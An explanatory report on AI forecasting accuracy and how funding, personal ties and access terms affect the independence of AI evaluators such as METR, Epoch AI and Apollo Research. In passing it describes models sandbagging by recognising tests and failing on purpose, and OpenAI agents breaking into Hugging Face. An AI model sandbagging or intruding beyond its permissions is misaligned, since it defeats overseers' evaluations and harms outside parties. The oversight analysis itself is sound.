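LEAP's experts had given much later dates in April and May, before METR's report. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this by 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters expected it slightly earlier, by 2047. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could take over AI research might not meet that definition, so some of the gap comes from the definitions, but it is far too large for them to explain fully.

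### Are forecasters who fear AI biased?

People who fear AI have a reason to favour early dates, which make action more urgent. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in AI development in the same post as their new forecast. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of falling for company hype.

The survey about 2025 allows a test of the suspicion that fear inflates forecasts. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. If fear had inflated their forecasts, they should have overestimated most things. They overestimated SWE-bench scores and public worry about technology, but underestimated cybersecurity scores, revenue and the help AI could give to someone making a biological or chemical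 weapon. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

The respondents were mostly AI Digest readers, so this comparison included few outright sceptics. The 2022 tournament had a wider mix of views, and there was no significant link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Neither the sceptics nor the more concerned forecasters can therefore use their record so far to show that their long-term forecasts are more reliable.

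Bias may also affect judgments that one-year questions don't test, such as how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Epoch AI explains that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, differ on this point. They could therefore agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises forecasters for being too slow to believe company insiders. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

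Todd partly agrees, finding that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Murphy and colleagues report that most of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings. A company's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, but forecasters who automatically scaled back every company claim would have done badly in this period.

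### Faster models, slower institutions

Forecasters can be right about AI's capabilities but wrong about its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They have founded a non-profit, STABL, to do work such as studying how institutions could speed up these steps.

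They also doubt many forecasts of AI automating AI research, because most of the tests behind those forecasts use tasks whose answers are easy to check. They ran their own trial of open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. METR likewise found that models still designed poor tests of AI.

In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. LEAP's experts find that comparison plausible. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be a "technology of the century", the level of electricity, and another 35% chance that it will reach one of the two levels above, which include agriculture and the rise of humans.

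The evidence on the pace of AI's effects is mixed. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Yet the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, nearly double the survey's median forecast of $16 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. Customers were buying AI much faster than a group of enthusiasts expected, although revenue doesn't measure how much those customers gained. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

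### What a forecasting institution needs

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. To score them, the Forecasting Research Institute will have to preserve the exact wording and every answer for eight years, and have staff to settle disputes. It also needs a rule, set in advance, for benchmarks that change or disappear. For example, AI Digest asked in its survey whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category during the year, so nobody could score the answers.

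Publishing every forecast prevents forecasters from remembering only their successes. *Planned Obsolescence* scores its author's December 2024 predictions and finds them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Grading still involves choices, such as how to combine the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress has run at 58% to 66% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027* when they group the predictions by category. When they count each prediction separately, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, but an outside grader with a rule chosen beforehand would be more convincing.

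A panel also needs members who disagree, since averaging their forecasts only removes errors that differ from person to person. Q16 PBC (2026), a company that planned its first full quarterly assessment of AI capability for October 2026, doesn't allow employees of the AI companies it assesses to join its panel. This removes a conflict of interest but excludes the people who know most about unreleased models. Q16 relies on volunteers who give a few hours a quarter, and it has no track record yet.

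AI may make forecasting much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while specialised AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. In Metaculus' latest tournament, professionals led the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference was not statistically significant. Researchers still need to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. When a forecaster built on a company's model predicts AI progress, it also depends on a product of one of the companies whose progress it is predicting.

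Finally, forecasters need income that doesn't depend on whether they predict AGI in 2028 or 2060. The AI Futures Project is funded by donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, so it could lose income if a change in its forecasts disappointed donors. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The page for Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, advertises Metaculus services including tournaments, private forecasting sites and professional forecasters. Paying clients can influence which questions get asked, though paying for a tournament doesn't buy a particular answer.

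## Can an assessor stay independent of the people who pay for it?

Assessors rely on donations, contracts or both. A donor can decline to renew a grant, and a client can insist on secrecy or hire someone else, so either can influence the work without asking for a particular result. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI.

### The FrontierMath contract

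In 2024, Epoch AI wanted a mathematics test that the models of the time would nearly always fail. It needed expert mathematicians to write original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve, and some days. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the organisation then approached several potential funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which contributed technical expertise as well as money.

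OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it received both the questions and the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the benchmark on its own models whenever it liked, while Google and Anthropic had to wait for Epoch AI to test theirs.

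Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI's next big launch. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI told some of them, but many did not know.

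On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and said the model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. A timeline by Effective Altruism Forum user bruce shows that Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from this that OpenAI owned the problems and had the answers.

The complaints came in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) wrote of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Some contributors had assumed that only Epoch AI would hold the problems. Critics added that a hard test is useful for improving a model, and that some mathematicians would have refused to help OpenAI do that. Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu apologised. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would be able to check OpenAI's scores with a held-out set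 that OpenAI had never seen. The project's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then pointed out that the held-out set did not exist yet.

Epoch AI was still finalising a set that would contain 50 of the commissioned problems. OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

### What was proved and what was only suspected

Epoch AI has admitted the secrecy. It waited about six weeks after the launch to tell the public who had paid, and about another month to disclose that OpenAI owned the problems. Many contributors worked without knowing either fact.

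Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. bruce quotes an OpenAI employee who denied it. The employee said that staff had downloaded FrontierMath long after they froze o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results on it only after choosing the version to announce. Outsiders can't check this, but o3's score of 25% supports it, because a model that had memorised most of the answers should have scored far higher.

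Access to the problems can also raise a score without any training on them. Suppose OpenAI had tested ten versions of o3 on 180 problems, each with a true success rate of 25%, and announced only the highest score. The standard error of each score would be about 3.2 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 30%, five points above the true rate. The employee's account, if accurate, rules this out too, because the staff had already chosen the version.

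Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The released model scored about 10%, below OpenAI's figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports several possible innocent explanations for the gap. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better test setup, more computation or a different selection of problems, since OpenAI's score came from a set of 180 and Epoch AI's from a newer set of 290.

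The change of problems can't account for the whole gap. If the newer set included all 180 old problems, a model that solved a quarter of them and none of the 110 additions would still have scored 15.5%. The rest of the difference must come from the model and how long it was allowed to reason. According to an update to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said OpenAI had given the model drastically longer to reason than its customers could. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the version on sale was different and smaller. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's 10%, though the 25% got the attention.

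Epoch AI published a score less than half as high as the one its client, OpenAI, had advertised, on a test OpenAI owned. It could do so because the contract protected its right to publish. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not control Epoch AI's findings, even though it had controlled what Epoch AI could disclose about the sponsorship.

The April test could not show whether access had helped OpenAI, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems. The held-out set was designed to answer that question, but 50 problems are enough to detect only a large effect. A model that solves 25% of such problems in the long run will usually score between 13% and 37% on a set that small, by chance alone. If a model had memorised the other answers, its score would fall sharply on the held-out problems, but an unfair gain of five points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

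### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to announce these arrangements publicly without waiting for complaints. It kept OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI later commissioned a further set of even harder problems. Epoch AI still notes beside the scores that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. This note helps careful readers, but Google and Anthropic still don't have the same opportunity to practise on those problems.

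A later project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, removes some of the problem by design. It consists of questions that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions for a sponsor to see. Epoch AI writes programs, called verifiers, that can recognise a correct answer. It charges companies to use them because each problem is laborious to create and drops out of the test once somebody solves it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for the project, it will offer access to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals.

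OpenAI is one of the customers for the verifiers. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a public list of its donors and clients, also includes a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" under OpenAI's name. In June of that year, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12. Wrong answer keys lower every company's score, so OpenAI's help finding them would benefit its rivals too. But a company that can see the answers is best placed to notice the errors that lowered its own models' scores. The list doesn't describe what each side did in the audit.

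### Three policies on company money

Epoch AI could have avoided the dispute by refusing, like METR, to work for AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, generally asks the companies to pay, and explains why in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| Assessor | Money from AI companies | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but it uses their models free of charge | Refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies; discloses remaining conflicts in its assessments |
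| Epoch AI | Paid projects, alongside donations | Looks for full editorial independence over publishable work; discloses sponsorship and data access |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees for evaluations | Takes no fees that depend on the findings and no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |

Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and for investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia. It prefers projects whose results it can publish. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, and any profit pays for public research. It also argues that clients who make important decisions about AI teach it which questions matter. For example, an electricity research institute helped it produce more accurate work on the energy AI training needs.

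Editorial independence protects what an assessor publishes about a project. It helps less when the work stays private, as some of Epoch AI's does, and it didn't prevent the secrecy over FrontierMath. It also doesn't stop an assessor from worrying about the next contract. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $500,000 a year and would normally stay for five years. If a harsh report makes the company 20 percentage points more likely to leave at once, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $500,000, even though the fee for that report is fixed. Apollo Research's ban on fees that depend on the findings doesn't remove this pressure. An evaluator with many clients of similar size can resist it better, but only a few companies make frontier models.

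Apollo Research argues that evaluators should charge for their work, at a fair price, as part of an established industry. Otherwise, it says, donors pay for services to some of the richest companies in the world. It bars employees with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. As a public benefit corporation, it can take investors, but its own rules exclude companies it evaluates.

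METR has tightened its rule on donations. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR would accept money from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that they direct, according to its *Why donate?*.

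The change removed a large potential source of money, because many people who work at AI companies are rich and worried about AI risk. METR also competes with those companies for staff. Barnes described hiring as the main limit on METR's research, and fundraising as one limit on hiring, because the companies' salaries were rising so fast. Even so, METR's *Updates* entry of 14 August 2026 reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, more than four times METR's share of the $38 million that the Audacious Project raised for it and the research organisation RAND in 2024.

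METR still accepts what it calls "significant" free use of the companies' models, which saves it money on both engineering and tests. The amount is probably manageable. In the January 2026 version of its time horizon test, METR ran a model six times on each of 228 tasks, or 1,368 attempts. If each attempt cost $100, an invented figure, testing one model would cost about $137,000 and testing 20 models a year would cost $2.7 million. METR could now afford that for models on sale. But it could not buy access to unreleased models at any price, so it depends on the companies more for that access than for the free tokens.

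### One donor's share of Epoch AI

A non-profit that takes little or no company money usually has to rely on philanthropists. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more and gives the amount for nearly all of them. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

| Donor | Total of listed donations, June 2022 to October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
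| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Four others | $565,000 | 1.1% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

These are shares of the listed donations, not of Epoch AI's whole income. Epoch AI gives no amount for a donation from Schmidt Sciences, which supported the pilot of Open Problems, and it leaves out smaller gifts. It also names its clients without saying how much they paid, so the public doesn't know what OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. The missing sums would have to come to about $13.7 million for Coefficient Giving's share of total income to fall to 75%. Company work may have brought in a good part of that.

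Epoch AI has also become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose $22.7 million grant in October 2026 is nearly half of all it has given to the organisation. All the other listed donors together gave $2.2 million in more than three and a half years. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the other donors could not keep Epoch AI near its present size, although it would have time to look for other money while it spent the latest grant.

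The form of the grants reduces the risk of interference. About 93% of Coefficient Giving's money came as general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it chooses. The rest was for a computing budget, a tracker of data centres and improvements to FrontierMath. A donor who gives general support can't steer research by choosing among project proposals, and has to wait until the next renewal to express displeasure. No published evidence suggests that Coefficient Giving has tried to change one of Epoch AI's findings. But staff who know that a single foundation pays most of their salaries may avoid a topic without being told to, which would leave no evidence.

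METR names a wider range of supporters on its website, including the UK AI Security Institute and two foundations, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, whose fortunes came from oil and early computing. It does not list Coefficient Giving. METR does not publish the amounts, so a reader can't calculate how much it depends on any one supporter. One donor can supply most of the money even when the list is long, as Epoch AI's list shows. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

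### When the donors own AI shares

Critics object that philanthropic money isn't independent of the AI industry either, since much of it now comes from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and the money available to check AI companies will likewise rise and fall with their share prices.

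In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that this would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Forbes gave a lower figure of roughly $300 billion (Fortune, 2026). If the owners gave away a tenth of the $370 billion each year, that would be $37 billion a year, about 6% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. Epoch AI and METR together would need only a tiny fraction of that.

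Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for this money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation, and calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much would arrive, because the potential donors at Anthropic were separate individuals.

Coefficient Giving's existing donors also have ties to Anthropic. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Anthropic named Moskovitz as an investor when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who also gives to Epoch AI, led the round. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose organization Schmidt Sciences supports both Epoch AI and METR, also invested.

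The size of the couple's stake is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a page on a reference site that compiles other people's reporting, puts it at $500 million and says they moved it into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. That would be a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026, and 22 times its October grant to Epoch AI. If this is right, the couple can no longer get richer from those shares. The conflict of interest is smaller but remains, because the amount they can give away still depends on Anthropic's valuation.

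In his interview, Berger denied that his organisation serves one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that it has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies do. He also argued that philanthropy is the natural source of money for safety work, because governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He said Redwood Research "clearly would not exist" without such support. Redwood, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November.

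Berger's second argument is stronger than his first, though it doesn't show that the money is free of conflicts. Critics have to compare that money with the alternatives, which in 2026 were mostly direct payment by the companies or no outside work at all. A pool of compulsory or shared industry money might be better, but nobody has yet created one on this scale.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* sets strict rules for employees. People who recommend grants must update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and the legal team can take them off a grant. Staff must declare any gift worth more than $50 that they can't refuse, and they may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary of the policy has no rule about what the donors own, so a grant officer with a few Anthropic shares would face more restrictions than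 a donor with a very large holding.

### Which way would the money push?

Funders' interests matter most if they all favour the same answer. Coefficient Giving has long treated AI as a serious danger, and some people in the industry criticise it for exaggerating the risk. A donor who fears AI has a reason to welcome evidence that its capabilities are advancing fast. So does a donor who owns AI shares, because investors pay more for companies whose products are improving quickly.

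A donor who is frightened of AI might welcome a damning report on the safety of Anthropic's models, while a shareholder would lose money from it. But both could welcome high estimates of AI capability, so an assessor that measures capability, as Epoch AI mostly does, needs to guard mainly against exaggeration.

The published record offers some reassurance. METR's trial with programmers, and later tests in which METR and Epoch AI found models falling short at AI research, would have been unwelcome both to shareholders and to people who wanted to warn of fast progress. These findings do not prove that the organisations are unbiased, since the results may have been too clear to present differently. But an assessor under strong pressure to make AI look impressive would have had reason to play them down.

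Having more donors helps most when their interests differ. One donor among ten can't force an assessor out of business as easily as a sole donor can, but if all ten own shares in Anthropic, a fall in its value would hurt them all at once. If a foundation held half its assets in AI shares and those shares lost 60% of their value, it would have 30% less money to draw on. An assessor funded by several such foundations would face a similar cut from each.

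Epoch AI increases this exposure by investing part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It says the gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This would be a reasonable hedge if its other income were fixed, but its donors also tend to get richer when AI shares rise, so its investments and donations are likely to rise and fall together. It would have the least money after a crash, when governments and investors would badly want to know whether AI progress had really stalled.

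The shares also give Epoch AI a small financial interest in a subject on which it publishes influential data. It describes them as part of a diversified portfolio, but its list of funders doesn't include their value or the companies' names. Holding broad funds or government bonds instead would avoid this concern, but Epoch AI would lose the hedge.

If the share sales go ahead, they will similarly test METR's ban on donations from AI company employees. The ban covers money that employees give or direct. Some of METR's income comes from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, in which many people contribute and staff choose the recipients. If an Anthropic employee gives to such a fund and the staff send money to METR, some of METR's budget has come from Anthropic shares, even though the employee didn't direct the donation. METR's short public statement of the rule doesn't cover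 this case, or donations from former employees who kept their shares.

### Colleagues, spouses and future employers

Personal ties can influence an assessor even when no money changes hands. The field is small, and the people who fund, produce and use its estimates often know one another. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Ryan Greenblatt, known for his forecasts of AI research at Redwood Research, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. Epoch AI has helped METR build a software engineering benchmark, so agreement between the two organisations is not fully independent confirmation.

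These links have practical advantages. Someone who has trained frontier models at OpenAI knows where a test is likely to fail, and an assessor that hired only people with no connection to the industry would have few engineers to choose from. Apollo Research's rule that staff with a financial interest must stand aside covers the clearest cases, such as an evaluator who still owns shares in a former employer, but a rule covering friendship or the hope of a better-paid job is harder to write.

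Epoch AI's second public controversy arose when staff left for the industry. In April 2025, three months after the FrontierMath dispute, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and other former Epoch AI researchers announced a company called Mechanize. Its stated aim was to make it possible to automate all work in the economy. It planned to build simulated workplaces where AI models could practise computer-based jobs and be graded on them. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot.

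Many of Epoch AI's supporters were dismayed. Some had backed it because they thought better information would help society prepare for AI or slow it down, and its researchers were now using what they had learned to speed AI up. A good study of why models fail at long tasks also shows a company what to sell to AI developers. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help to advance AI, but says it chooses them to improve public understanding. Since its staff disagree about whether faster progress is good, some were always likely to join or start AI companies.

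Mechanize's founding doesn't show that anyone distorted research while at Epoch AI. Erdil had argued that AI able to do all human work was much further away than many people at AI companies believed, which someone trying to impress investors would be unlikely to say. A sceptic could reply that someone who believes large obstacles remain has a good reason to found a company that sells the means of removing them. Both are guesses about motive, and the research should be judged on its data and methods, which other people can check.

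An evaluator who is negotiating for a job with OpenAI, or for investment from one of its backers, has an interest in how OpenAI's models score during the talks, even if she owns none of its shares. Her employer can't forbid her to leave, and a long ban on joining AI companies would make hiring harder. But the employer can require her to report serious talks when they begin and move her to work on another company's models, as it would if she held OpenAI shares. These steps protect the current evaluation, but they can't undo any influence her job or funding prospects had on the earlier choice of what to study.

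## What do assessors give up in return for access?

Developers that let an assessor test an unreleased model usually limit what the assessor may publish. Deeper access lets an assessor answer harder questions, but other people are then less able to check the answers.

### Five levels of access

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access describe how much of a model an assessor can see. Answering many questions about AI progress also requires information about the developer, so a fuller scale of access runs from having an ordinary customer account to working in the developer's office.

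| What the assessor can use | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| The public product | What can customers do with this model now? |
| A model before release | What will the next model be able to do, perhaps without its safeguards? |
| The model's raw reasoning | Was the model really trying, and did it solve the task honestly? |
| Internal documents and staff | Does the company's own evidence support its claims? |
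| Embedded work inside the company | What happens during training and everyday internal use? |

Anyone with an account can repeat a test of the public product. Assessors with early access can report on a model before customers depend on it. Some testers also get versions that answer requests the public version would refuse. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups that tested GPT-5 for biological and cybersecurity risks used it both with and without its safety measures.

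A model's raw reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, can change how assessors interpret a score. For example, if a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, its reasoning may show that the score understates its ability because it recognised the test and failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that assessors who could read the reasoning identified behaviour of this kind that they might otherwise have missed. A written plan to fail is stronger evidence than the absence of one, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

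Documents and interviews let an assessor check a company's account of its own tests, for example whether the company ran a benchmark ten times and published the best result. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal material from Anthropic, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic still decided what to share, so METR could test Anthropic's claims more easily than it could discover what was missing.

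An embedded assessor works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of the model alone also cannot measure risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An embedded assessor could also compare benchmark scores with the work AI does for the company's staff, which Naam had to estimate from published figures.

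### From secrecy to redaction

When METR's team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains. By November 2025, OpenAI let outside assessors publish, but only after approving the text in writing. OpenAI said it checked for confidential information and factual errors, and it had approved reports including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1.

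OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which defined confidential information very broadly. The definition covered the contract's own terms and anything an assessor produced with a model that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date. An assessor might find that an early version of a model can write dangerous computer viruses, and OpenAI might then release a different version. The assessor would need permission to publish the finding even after the launch, because the early version was never released. One excerpt ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be of little use to anyone deciding how to respond to the model.

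METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information on how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

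The companies could still have METR remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that it removed some interesting supporting details without saying so.

Each company could also leave the pilot without any announcement until it approved the release of its information. Silent exits can distort a report as unpublished trials distort medical evidence. Suppose ten companies join a similar study and two of them have serious problems. If one of those two leaves, the report will cover nine companies, and the share with serious problems will appear as 11% instead of 20%. The four companies in METR's report all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. Companies could also have threatened to leave during negotiations, though there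 is no evidence that any did.

### "Strong working relationships"

METR admits that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. This was part of the reason it offered the silent exit, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

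A careful editor would cut weak and marginal claims anyway, so those omissions matter only if METR was more lenient with weak claims that flattered a company. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because a regulator or large customer may want to know which developer is furthest ahead or takes the most care. METR had gathered similar evidence from four developers at the same time, so it could have made a comparison that few other organisations could.

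METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the process is a reason to believe what it published. The admission mainly affects how to interpret what the report leaves out. If METR doesn't mention a problem at one of the companies, that is weaker evidence that the problem doesn't exist than it would be from an assessor that didn't risk losing access.

### Two reviews of one report

The newer terms did not replace the older ones everywhere. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the researchers changed some wording but none of their conclusions after its feedback. They worked only from Anthropic's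 internal version of the report.

Sixteen days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the same document. This time METR saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The terms differed partly because Anthropic had engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before it announced its new arrangements for evaluators.

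A veto matters even when the company doesn't use it. The public sees only the reviews a company allowed, so a long run of unredacted reviews can't show how often the company blocked one. Reviewers also know about the veto as they write, which may affect what they say. Anyone comparing two METR reports therefore has to check the terms of each to see who had final approval.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

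In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto what it publishes.

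Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. These evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate and to hold no shares in it. METR meets the financial part fairly well, apart from its free use of models. But a team that works on Anthropic's computers, in its offices and with its permission depends on Anthropic for its daily work. Any embedded assessor would have the same problem.

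### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings). All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

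Apollo Research describes its own arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for METR and Goodfire in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor and host | Access | Further details on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require certain redactions |
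| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions must concern confidential information, not merely unfavourable findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
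| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. METR can choose what to look for within the training run it examines, but it can't decide to study a different run.

Transluce's terms limit public disclosure most where the public has no other source of information. Its staff will test at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use. If that model is far more capable than anything on sale, Transluce can tell only the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. Disputes about access and redactions can go no higher than the same committee, and Transluce names no arbiter outside OpenAI and its foundation.

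OpenAI also reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Such checks are necessary, but the power to approve people would also let OpenAI turn away a known critic, and a company that chooses among assessors can pick a lenient one. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

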